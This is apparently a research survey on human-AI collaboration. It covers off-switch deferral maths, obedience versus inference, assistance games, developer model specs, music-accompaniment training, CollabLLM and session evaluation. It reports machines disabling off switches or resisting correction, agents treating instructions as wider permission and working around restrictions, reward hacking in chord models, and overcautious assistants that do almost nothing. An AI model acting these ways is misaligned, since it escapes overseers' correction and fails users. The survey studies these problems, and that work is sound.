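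Deferring to a human helps less when the human makes mistakes. Suppose a coding assistant proposes 100 edits, each worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and 90 of them are good. If the assistant makes them all, the total is 700 points. A perfect programmer would stop the 10 bad ones, raising the total to 900. A programmer who misjudges one edit in ten would allow 81 good edits and one bad one, for a total of 790. Deferring therefore gains 2 points per edit with the perfect programmer and 0.9 with the fallible one.

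If *p* is the probability that an edit is good and *e* is the programmer's error rate, the gain from deferring is

20(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) − 10*pe*,

provided *p* is high enough that acting beats doing nothing. The first term is the harm that the programmer prevents, and the second is the good work that the programmer blocks.

| Machine's confidence that the edit is good | Programmer never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% of the time |
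|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +6.0 | +4.7 | +2.1 |
| 0.9 | +2.0 | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| 0.99 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

A machine that is 90 percent confident gains by deferring to the programmer as long as the programmer errs no more than 18 percent of the time. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is 2 percent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a machine whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

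incentive to defer = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrides the machine's best guess. The incentive disappears when the machine is sure of its best guess or when the human's choices depend little on the action's value. The paper's example is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

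The game also leaves out the harm from waiting, which is large in real-time work. If waiting subtracts one point per edit, the gain of 0.9 becomes a loss of 0.1. A real-time partner therefore needs most of its permissions in advance. A pianist can agree before a concert that the accompanist may change chords but not the key, and this takes no time during the performance.

### Misplaced confidence

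Overconfidence distorts this choice, as it does the choice between acting and asking. Suppose an assistant is 99 percent confident in each edit in a batch, but its true chance of being right is only 70 percent for some of them. Deferring to a programmer who errs 10 percent of the time loses 0.8 points on each edit where the confidence is justified and gains 4.7 points on each of the others. Deferring is better overall if the assistant is overconfident about more than about 15 percent of the edits.

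Irreversible actions strengthen the case for deferring. If a bad edit scores −200 because nobody can undo it, deferring to the same programmer gains 0.8 points per edit even when the 99 percent confidence is justified.

A designer could make the machine artificially unsure, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the machine had more actions to choose from.

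Even a properly uncertain machine might not defer if it can learn about the goal in other ways. It may do better by disabling its off switch, gathering the information and deciding for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites work by Carey showing that a machine can resist correction if it starts with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality.

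Some later models use rewards, rather than uncertainty about the goal, to make the machine defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses whether to act or ask at each of many steps, and its incentive to ask comes from rewards that it learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) identifies a small set of reward functions that guarantee the machine will accept correction in a one-round game where information may be incomplete. Both approaches still require the designer to get the rewards right.

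### Obedience and inference compared

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step but may do something else. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate.

A robot that infers what a person wants can do better than one that obeys each order. Suppose that before each run-through, a pianist presses one of two buttons to have the accompaniment program end softly or loudly, and hits the wrong one one time in five. The pianist asks for a soft ending four times and then a loud one. If both preferences were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 64 to 1 that the pianist prefers a soft ending. An inferring program ends softly and is almost certainly right, while an obedient one follows the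 latest request and ends loudly.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders, using a correct model, does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys, and strictly better if the person ever errs. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are actually best. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person is less reliable, but it also learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

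Suppose the first four requests came in an empty hall and the fifth in a full one, where the audience absorbs some of the sound. The pianist has a good reason to want a louder ending, but the program's model doesn't account for the audience, so the program treats the request as a slip and overrules the pianist as confidently as before.

In simulations, each robot chose among 10 actions, and the person's preferences were weights on 10 features of those actions. Robots that lacked some of these features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with exactly the right features, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

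The proposed remedy uses a property of maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. A robot using this method follows a first order whenever any preferences in its model could justify it. If the preferences the robot estimates often fail to justify the orders it receives, its model is probably missing something.

For example, suppose a program describes endings only by loudness and speed, and can play one that is soft and slow (−1, −1), medium (0, 0), or loud and fast (1, 1). If the pianist asks for the medium ending, no weights on loudness and speed make it the best, because any weights that favour medium over soft and slow favour loud and fast even more. The pianist must have made a mistake or care about something other than loudness and speed.

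The robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led to the same action. If the check fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

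The check would not catch the case of the full hall, though. The only choices are a soft ending and a loud one, and some preference justifies either request, so both pass. The remedy also assumes that people rarely make serious mistakes, and Milli and colleagues accept that real human errors don't follow their formula. During the trial, the robot would obey even a disastrous order.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That conclusion is most convincing for orders that limit what a system may do. If an AI accompanist misjudges a pianist's taste, it spoils an ending, and the pianist's next request will help correct the misjudgment, but an assistant that wrongly infers permission to delete records may not get another order to learn from.

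### Assistance games with real people

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses one based on the construction game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and both can act at every step. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

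A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place or remove blocks were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from decision-making. A neural network predicts the house plan and the person's next action, and a search through possible sequences of moves uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next move.

The assistant practised with a simulated partner based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Simulated partners that only pursued the goal built too fast, finishing at least 96 percent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 percent for real people. Partners that only imitated the recordings were too slow, finishing no more than 18 percent. The team then combined imitation with planning, which produced a partner that finished 44 percent.

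In tests with this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the partner's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by copying a human expert reduced them only to 241.

The team then recruited 16 people. Each built one house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

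The assistant's response to corrections particularly impressed participants. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others as well. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole wall, as Milli's inferring robot would. The assistant might therefore remove too many blocks if someone broke one to make a window, though that mistake is easy to repair in Minecraft.

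This is good evidence that a machine can take useful initiative while uncertain about a person's goal, but the study did not test whether the assistant would obey limits. Nobody gave it an order it had reason to refuse, or told it to leave part of the house alone. In some early experiments, the team rewarded the assistant only for its own correct actions. They warn that such a reward could encourage it to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

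Two studies extend the approach. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models that can ask what a user means. The assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user in the test, which makes the test more realistic. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify games that a robot can solve exactly, because the human's first action reveals the goal. This requires the human to choose actions for what they communicate and the robot to interpret them that way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the idea on a simple block-building task.

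### The rules that developers write

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the latest version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published the equivalent for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI relies more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character.

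OpenAI's rules on scope work in layers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A user can therefore direct almost everything about a task but cannot change its outer limits. Mowshowitz adds that a model may not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and must support human attempts to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic likewise asks Claude to stay within the limits approved by the people responsible for it and not to undermine their ability to correct it.

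OpenAI wants the model to warn users when it disagrees, but not to overrule them. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made, which is how Milli's inferring robot treats its predictions. OpenAI is giving up some of the benefit of inference to protect against a wrong model of the user. That is a sensible trade, given how badly a missing feature can mislead an inferring robot.

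Anthropic puts more emphasis on how to refuse. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to either help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back. Claude can keep its reasons to itself, but it can't deliberately do worse work while implying that this is its best. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". OpenAI's models can refuse too. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer.

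A system can disobey by refusing an instruction, which resembles the machine switching itself off in the off-switch game, or by overruling the person, which resembles bypassing the switch. A refusal leaves the person free to do the task some other way. Refusing isn't always harmless, though, since a car that stops driving on a motorway creates a new danger.

Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before irreversible, destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's models must treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. But the new version of OpenAI's rules also lets users override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could set. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little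 practical difference.

Models don't always follow such rules. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases of agents taking routine instructions as wider permission. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Developers also have little outside help in writing the rules. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on writing model specs and lists eight open problems.

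### What too much deference costs

A system that always defers can't do better than the person it works for. In the example of the 100 edits, deferring to a programmer who errs 10 percent of the time blocks nine bad edits but also nine good ones. The lost good edits are easy to overlook because nobody sees the improvements they would have made.

The Minecraft experiments show that an assistant can be too cautious. One version learned to avoid mistakes by doing almost nothing, so it was no help. Another acted only when it was highly confident about the person's next move, and it built just 2 percent of the house.

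An assistant that approves every plan can be as wasteful as one that does nothing, because the programmer can't tell from its approval whether a plan is sound. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on human ratings encourages this sort of failure, because raters sometimes approve of unhelpful answers and a system trained to produce single replies that get high ratings has little incentive to ask questions or express doubt.

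Often the system can share what it knows and still leave the decision to the person. In the earlier example, the assistant is 90 percent confident in an edit and works with a programmer who errs 30 percent of the time. Deferring silently loses 1.3 points per edit. If the assistant explains its reasons and this halves the programmer's error rate, deferring gains 0.35 points instead.

When a pianist jumps back to the first verse by mistake, an AI accompanist has no time to explain the mistake. It should jump back too, because the mistake does little harm if both players make it, and they can discuss it after the performance.

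## Training a partner to adapt

When a pianist jumps back by mistake, an accompanist that follows has to continue from a point the score didn't lead to. A model trained only on finished songs has no examples of this, because scores leave out wrong chords, recoveries and the small adjustments two players make while working out where the music is going. Developers have therefore begun to train accompanists, and chat assistants too, by having them practise with a simulated partner, as the Minecraft assistant did.

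### How errors build up

Most generative music models are first trained by imitation, learning to predict what comes next in a song from what came before. During training, the preceding music is always correct because it comes from the song. In performance, it includes the model's own earlier output, so one bad prediction puts the model in a situation that training did not cover. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Zheng and colleagues, who trained StreamMUSE's accompaniment model by imitation alone, call it an inherent challenge in this kind of streaming.

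A hypothetical example shows why recovery matters so much. Suppose a model plays a wrong chord one time in 20 after a right one. If it recovers from a wrong chord half the time, about 9 percent of its chords will be wrong in the long run. If it recovers only one time in 20, half its chords will be wrong. This second model would gain far more from learning to recover half the time than from halving its rate of new mistakes, which would still leave about 33 percent of its chords wrong.

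Live accompaniment also guarantees some mistakes. Let *x*ₜ be the melody at time step *t* and *y*ₜ the chord. An online model has to produce each output without seeing what its partner is doing at that moment or will do later:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each chord depends only on past melody and past chords. The current note *x*ₜ is missing from the right-hand side because the pianist plays it at the same moment the chord sounds. The model has to predict that note, and will sometimes be wrong even with good training.

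### Three steps in training ReaLchords

In *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained a model under this constraint to add chords to a melody. Musicians later played with a ReaLchords model through ReaLJam.

Training began with imitation, using 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords from popular songs. The resulting model was a poor partner because, if its first few chords didn't fit the melody, it continued with its own progression regardless of the melody.

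The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The model accompanied whole melodies from the collection, so it had to continue from its own mistakes. Two kinds of neural network then scored the finished piece. One summarises the melody and the chords separately and measures how well the summaries match, which makes it sensitive to harmony. The other processes melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they belong to the same song, which improves timing more. The team could train both without human ratings by pairing melodies with chords from other songs to make bad examples.

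During this practice, the team also used distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher. The teacher receives the entire melody, including the part still to come. Training penalizes the student for any chord to which the teacher assigns a low probability given the upcoming notes. The student doesn't receive those notes in advance, so it can avoid the penalty only by predicting them from the melody so far.

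The team measured harmony with the note-in-chord ratio, the share of time steps at which the melody note belongs to the chord. Over a C major chord (C, E and G), a melody note of C counts as a match and a D does not. Each note of a major scale belongs to three of the seven basic chords built on that scale, so an accompanist picking among them at random would score 43 percent. Real songs score about 71 percent, since melodies often pass through notes outside the chord.

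| Model | Note-in-chord ratio | Variety of chord lengths (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.0% | 2.21 |
| Distillation without the reward networks | 46.4% | 1.80 |
| ReaLchords | 48.2% | 1.35 |
| ReaLchords, with short passages scored separately | 54.3% | 1.66 |
| Teacher, which sees the whole melody | 63.7% | 1.90 |
| Real songs | 70.9% | 2.19 |

The imitation model did worse than random chords in the right key would. Most of the improvement came from distillation. Scoring short passages separately also helped, probably because a score for the whole piece penalizes a brief slip too heavily, even if the model corrects it at once. Ten musicians who compared eight-second clips preferred all three trained versions to the imitation model, and both versions of ReaLchords to distillation alone.

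Both versions of ReaLchords also recovered after the melody abruptly changed key, but the imitation model did not. Without anyone planning it, they learned to stay silent for the first few beats. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues think this came from a trade-off between the penalty for silence and the low reward for a bad guess. Human improvisers also often wait a few bars before playing with an unfamiliar partner.

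### When following becomes empty

However, the last column of the table shows that ReaLchords used a much narrower range of chord lengths than real songs do. It mostly held each chord for two or four beats, and the team suspected that it was choosing "safer" progressions. In a follow-up paper, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) identified this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training reward through behaviour that the designers did not want.

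Suppose a pianist improvises in C major and spends 60 percent of the time on the notes C, E and G. A program that plays only C major chords scores 60 percent, more than any online model in the table. Once it has found the key, its chords fit even though it ignores everything the pianist does within that key.

Distillation allows a similar shortcut, because it penalizes the student much more for playing chords the teacher rejects than for leaving out chords the teacher would accept. If the teacher considers four chords equally good, a student that always plays the same one loses 1.4 points per chord (the logarithm of 4), compared with 4.6 for a chord the teacher gives a 1 percent probability. But distillation can't be the only cause, because the model in the 2025 experiments still lost much of its variety without a further remedy, even though distillation had a weight of only 0.001.

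Rules against specific shortcuts help only with those shortcuts. ReaLchords lost points for holding a chord beyond eight beats, for too much silence and for stopping early. When the team removed all three penalties, the share of silence rose from 5 to 28 percent. In the 2025 experiments, the model lost points if it repeated one chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid this penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

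### Rewarding realistic accompaniment

The remedy in the 2025 paper is a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. If *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is real, the model receives an extra reward of −ln(1 − *D*). This is 0.11 when *D* is 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.9. The discriminator easily identifies two alternating chords as unrealistic, so the model receives little extra reward for them.

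The discriminator sees only the chords. A model could score well with the discriminator by playing the chords of a plausible song regardless of what the pianist plays, but it would then lose the reward for fitting the melody. When the team showed the discriminator the melody as well, harmony and variety got worse, perhaps because the discriminator began to memorise songs from the training data.

The discriminator also has to keep learning, or the model will find its blind spots. But if it learns too quickly, it will reject everything the model plays. The reward then stays near zero whatever the model does, so the model can't learn from it. For the first 200 rounds of training, the team updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the model. After that, they updated it only when the extra reward had averaged more than 1 over the last three rounds (a *D* of about 0.63), meaning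 the model had caught up. This happened 27 times in the remaining 800 rounds.

To measure variety, the team used the Vendi score. It takes *N* chord sequences, computes the similarity of every pair, puts the results in a table and divides them by *N*. If the eigenvalues of that table are *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, the score is

exp(−∑ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ).

The result is the effective number of different sequences. Two identical sequences count as 1, two completely unrelated ones count as 2, and two with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75. Random chords would also score high, so a high score isn't good in itself. The score also depends on the set of melodies, so only scores in the same row of the next table are comparable.

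Each cell gives the note-in-chord ratio, then the Vendi score.

| Partner | Imitation only | ReaLchords | New method without the discriminator | New method | Real songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed melodies from the training collections | 0.368 / 29.5 | 0.484 / 21.0 | 0.476 / 20.8 | 0.497 / 26.6 | 0.727 / 27.9 |
| Fixed melodies from a new collection | 0.362 / 16.4 | 0.475 / 8.4 | 0.447 / 8.0 | 0.470 / 11.3 | 0.784 / 11.0 |
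| Simulated adaptive partner | 0.650 / 18.1 | 0.626 / 7.5 | 0.540 / 5.7 | 0.648 / 12.9 | – |
| Twelve musicians | 0.448 / 12.5 | 0.462 / 9.8 | not tested | 0.467 / 11.8 | – |

With fixed melodies, the discriminator restored most of the lost variety. The column without the discriminator is the fairest comparison, because the team also trained the new method on more songs than ReaLchords. The gain in harmony over ReaLchords is much less certain. Over three training runs on the familiar collections, the new method averaged 0.497 for harmony, with a standard deviation of 0.017, and ReaLchords averaged 0.486. The new method's chords also contain about 6 percent more notes, which makes them slightly more likely to match the melody.

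### Why the simulation and the musicians disagreed

The simulated adaptive partner was a second model, which improvised melodies. The imitation-only model had the best harmony and the most variety with this partner, but the worst harmony of the three models with the twelve musicians. A developer who tested only with the simulated partner would have chosen it.

The simulated partner was probably doing the adapting. The team had trained it to fit melodies to chords, and it scored 0.654 when improvising over fixed chords from real songs, which can't respond to it. It could therefore score 0.650 with the imitation model even if that model didn't adjust. The imitation model led by default, as the recordings did when jazz pianists played along without knowing they were recordings.

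The musicians, most of whom had played an instrument for more than ten years, gave the models a harder test. Each played with three unnamed systems at 80 beats a minute, first performing a set melody, then improvising with a change of key halfway through, and finally improvising while watching the upcoming chords. They rated each system from 1 to 5 for how well the harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. The new method had the highest average on all three. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control.

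Harmony scores with the musicians ranged only from 0.448 to 0.467, so the musicians were probably responding to something other than harmony, and variety is the most likely candidate. A pianist can't tell that a program has adapted if it plays the same two chords before and after a change.

All three models scored far lower with people than with the simulated partner, but some of that gap may come from the equipment. The live system committed to its chords four beats at a time, or three seconds at this tempo, while in the simulations each chord could depend on the melody up to the previous sixteenth note. The delay was the same for every model, so it doesn't explain the change in their ranking.

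### The melody always leads

During training, the chord models accompany melodies from finished songs, which can't change in response to the chords. If a model introduces an interesting chord, no pianist takes up the idea, so the model can never earn a reward for suggesting it. Both papers acknowledge that treating the melody as the leader and the chords as the follower is a first step. A model trained this way may end up leading by accident, but it won't learn when leading would help.

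Most of the work surveyed in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) trains models to produce music that listeners prefer. The largest project, MusicRL, collected about 300,000 comparisons between pairs of generated pieces, but such comparisons don't show how a second player would have responded. To learn when to lead, a model needs a practice partner that can respond and a reward that depends on what happens next.

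### Rewarding what a reply leads to

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a chat assistant with both. Chat is turn-based, so timing isn't a problem, but the assistant still has to choose between doing what the person asked and taking some initiative. As Laidlaw and colleagues argued, training on ratings of single replies gives an assistant little incentive to ask questions, because the benefit of asking comes later.

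CollabLLM estimates the later benefit by simulation. For each possible reply *m*, the assistant continues the conversation with a simulated user several times, and the training program averages the scores of the results:

value of *m* = average of *R*(conversation so far + *m* + simulated continuation).

The score *R* has three parts. It rises with how well the final document, program or answer meets the user's goal. A language model awards up to one point for how engaging the conversation was. The score falls by up to one point for length, so that the assistant can't raise it just by prolonging the conversation. To limit computation, the team simulated only the next few turns, and found that two was a good compromise.

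The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, which the team instructed to play a person with a goal and to match the style of the earlier messages. In one test, this user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and its final version was still wrong after a correction. CollabLLM asked about the details first and then wrote the function correctly. A judge that rated only the first reply scored the untrained assistant's code above CollabLLM's question, but the question scored higher when the rating was based on simulated continuations of the conversation.

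The team trained Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and compared the result with the original model and with a version only instructed to be proactive. With simulated users, the original model solved 9.3 percent of programming tasks, the instructed version 11.0 percent, and the CollabLLM version that performed best overall 13.0 percent. For mathematics problems, the figures were 11.0, 12.5 and 16.5 percent.

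CollabLLM's tendency to ask questions also carried over to a test it had not been trained for. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the untrained model, but also on 28 percent of clear ones, up from 10 percent. If one question in ten is ambiguous, then for every 1,000 questions it would make about 37 more useful requests for clarification than the untrained model and about 163 more needless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much needless questions annoy the user.

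### What 201 writers found

The team then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. According to *CollabLLM*, Microsoft's summary of the project, the trained assistant scored 0.12 points higher than the better of the two baselines for document quality and 0.14 higher for the interaction, both on ten-point scales, and saved 129 seconds.

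The paper's headline figure is a 17.6 percent increase in satisfaction, but the average rating rose by only about 1 percent. The headline figure is the gap in percentage points between the shares of top ratings, since 56.9 percent of CollabLLM's users gave their document a score of 9 to 10, compared with 39.3 percent of the untrained model's users. The two accounts of the time saved are consistent, since 129 seconds is 10.4 percent of a session of about 21 minutes.

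With about 67 people per assistant, a difference of 0.12 points is weak evidence that the documents were better. If individual ratings typically vary by one point, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.17. The comments do suggest that people noticed the change in behaviour. One user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a CollabLLM user said it raised things they had never thought of. Another said it asked for information they had already given.

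### Simulated users who behave more like people

A language model that plays a user tends to be more cooperative, clear and predictable than real people, who leave things out, rephrase confusingly and lose patience. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters by training identical assistants with different simulated users. One assistant practised with a model role-playing a user. Another practised with the same model after the team had trained it to imitate real users' messages from a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

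In one study, 283 people compared replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. They chose the assistant that had practised with the role-playing model over the untrained one 51 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They chose the assistant that had practised with the imitator of real users 58 percent of the time over the untrained one, and 57 percent of the time over the one that had practised with the role-playing model. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a better assistant, but a larger imitator did.

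As in the music experiments, an evaluation with the wrong partner would have hidden this. Training raised the score of the role-player's assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the role-player, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 when it talked to the imitator. The smaller gain with the imitator is a useful warning, but even those 12 points led to no measurable preference among people.

CollabLLM showed some benefit with people even though it used a role-player. The results don't contradict each other, because CollabLLM's assistant was larger and its reward included the finished work and the length of the conversation. But they suggest that CollabLLM would gain from more realistic practice.

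Realistic simulated users create another problem, because real users seldom say what they think of a reply. For *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label about 239,000 turns from real conversations, and it classed 14 percent as criticism, 1 percent as praise and the rest as neutral. The team therefore trained simulated users to write down a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. Using that rating as the reward worked as well as using a separate judge and took less than half the computation.

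The private thoughts are still Gemini's guesses about what users were thinking, and the largest simulated user's ratings had a correlation of only 0.45 with the reference ratings. The same model is also now both partner and judge. This may make reward hacking easier, because an assistant that finds a way to inflate the model's ratings doesn't also have to score well with an independent judge.

### Practising with many partners

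Another way to prepare an AI system for unfamiliar partners is to train it with a wide range of partners. Much of this research uses *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together in a shared kitchen. Players move at the same time and constantly get in each other's way, so the game resembles a duet more than a chat does.

An agent that practises only with copies of itself often plays badly with anyone else. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two copies may learn always to walk clockwise, a habit that fails when a person comes the other way. Researchers therefore train a population of partners separately, so that they form different habits, and keep some partly trained versions to stand in for beginners.

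Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent practised with six partners, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of training. It also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. In the test, 73 people played with it and five other agents in two kitchens that it had never seen but four of the others had trained in. It earned the highest scores, and players rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

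The agent also learned to act differently with different partners. In one situation, it is holding an onion and can put it in either of two pots. It uses the nearer pot when its partner is well trained, leaving the partner to add what is missing. With a poorly trained partner, it walks to the other pot, where its onion completes a soup. An accompanist could similarly keep a simple, steady beat for a beginner and leave more to an expert.

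It seems worth including partners who play badly in an agent's training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains an agent with varied and deliberately imperfect partners. In tests with 40 human players, this agent coordinated well and collided with them less often per delivery. For an accompanist, the equivalent would be practicing with pianists who rush, skip bars or change key without warning.

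### A reward for leading

Partner variety alone teaches an agent to cope with whatever its partner does. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that this can produce a dependable generalist that never steers the team towards a better way of working. They add a reward for influence, which is close to a reward for leading. One network predicts from the current situation how likely a teammate is to make a consequential move within the next few steps. A second network makes the same prediction but also takes the agent's action as input. The agent earns the amount by which the second prediction exceeds the first, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.2 and a fall earns nothing.

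Influence can also be useless or harmful. When Sheng and Paleja tried rewarding handovers directly, agents sometimes passed objects back and forth without getting closer to a finished soup. The researchers therefore use the influence reward only to build a varied pool of practice teams. The final agent learns to work with these teams and gets a bonus when play starts to resemble that of the higher-scoring ones.

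Thirty people tested the agent in three kitchens. Ten played with it one-on-one, and the other 20 played in pairs with it as a third teammate. Teams with the agent scored significantly higher than teams with either rival agent in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In a kitchen run like an assembly line, teams of one person and the agent averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 with the rivals. In a kitchen where players depend on each other for ingredients, teams of two people and the agent averaged 479 points, compared with 435 and 423. Participants still trusted their human teammates more than the agents.

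That is some evidence that a machine can learn to lead usefully, but this one had plenty of time to do so, because the game advanced only after every player had chosen a move. Music, by contrast, continues when a pianist hesitates over the next chord, so an AI accompanist can lead only by acting before the beat arrives.

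## Measuring a partnership over a whole session

An AI accompanist that acts before the beat can improve one bar but make the next ten minutes worse. Suppose it answers a pianist's plain C major chord with a striking chord from another key. A listener who hears only that bar may rate it highly, but the pianist was about to return to the verse and now has to follow the new harmony or play against it. If each reply is rated separately, the accompanist gets full credit for the chord, and the chord's effect on the rest of the session isn't counted. Ratings of first replies in the CollabLLM experiments had the same limitation.

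The person also changes during a session. In *A Subsumption Agent for Collaborative Free Improvisation* (Linson, Dobbyn and colleagues, 2015), eight expert improvisers each played three duets with a program called Odessa. Six of them said they got used to it and engaged with it better over the three duets. Odessa doesn't learn, so the improvement came from the players. An evaluator who compared only the first and last duets could easily have credited the improvement to the program.

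A useful evaluation covers the whole session. It first measures the joint result and how quickly the partners recover when something changes. It then estimates who influenced whom, how much effort the person put in, and how much control they had. It repeats these measurements over several sessions.

### The joint result and a change of key

The joint result is what the partners produce together, compared with what the person produces alone. For a duet, listeners can rate recordings without knowing which system is playing. For a programmer and an assistant, the result should include whether the code passes its tests today and whether the programmer can still modify it a week later.

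An average over the session can hide a serious weakness. In a perturbation test, the evaluator has something change abruptly and measures how the partnership recovers. Suppose a pianist plays five blocks of equal length with each of two accompanists, and changes key after the first block. These invented scores show how well the two parts fit, from 0 to 1:

| Accompanist | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Mean |
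|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The means are equal, but the pianist's two sessions are very different. A is the better partner until the key changes, then nearly useless, then good again. If each block lasts two minutes, A spends four minutes below its usual level.

Which accompanist is better depends on how often the pianist changes key. If the pianist changes key every *n* blocks and A always recovers in the same way, A averages 0.9 − 0.9/*n*, which is 0.6 for a change every three blocks, 0.72 for every five and 0.81 for every ten. A therefore suits a pianist who stays in one key for a long time, and B suits one who changes key often.

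B's score may be constant because B follows the new key at once, or because it plays something that fits equally well in any key, such as a drum pattern. The evaluator can check which by combining B's recorded part with a different pianist's performance. If the fit is just as good, B was probably ignoring its partner.

A's recovery is ambiguous too. The score would also return to 0.9 if the accompanist never changed key and the pianist gave up and went back to the old one. An evaluator should record the key of each part separately. A second session without a key change also helps to show how much the score drifts when people get tired or warm up.

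It matters who knows about the change beforehand. *Follow the sound of my violin* (Klein, Wood and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Badino and colleagues in which only the leader of a string quartet knew about each perturbation. Communication within the group, estimated from head movements, increased afterwards. With an AI accompanist, the equivalent is to show the new key only to the pianist.

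### Estimating who influenced whom

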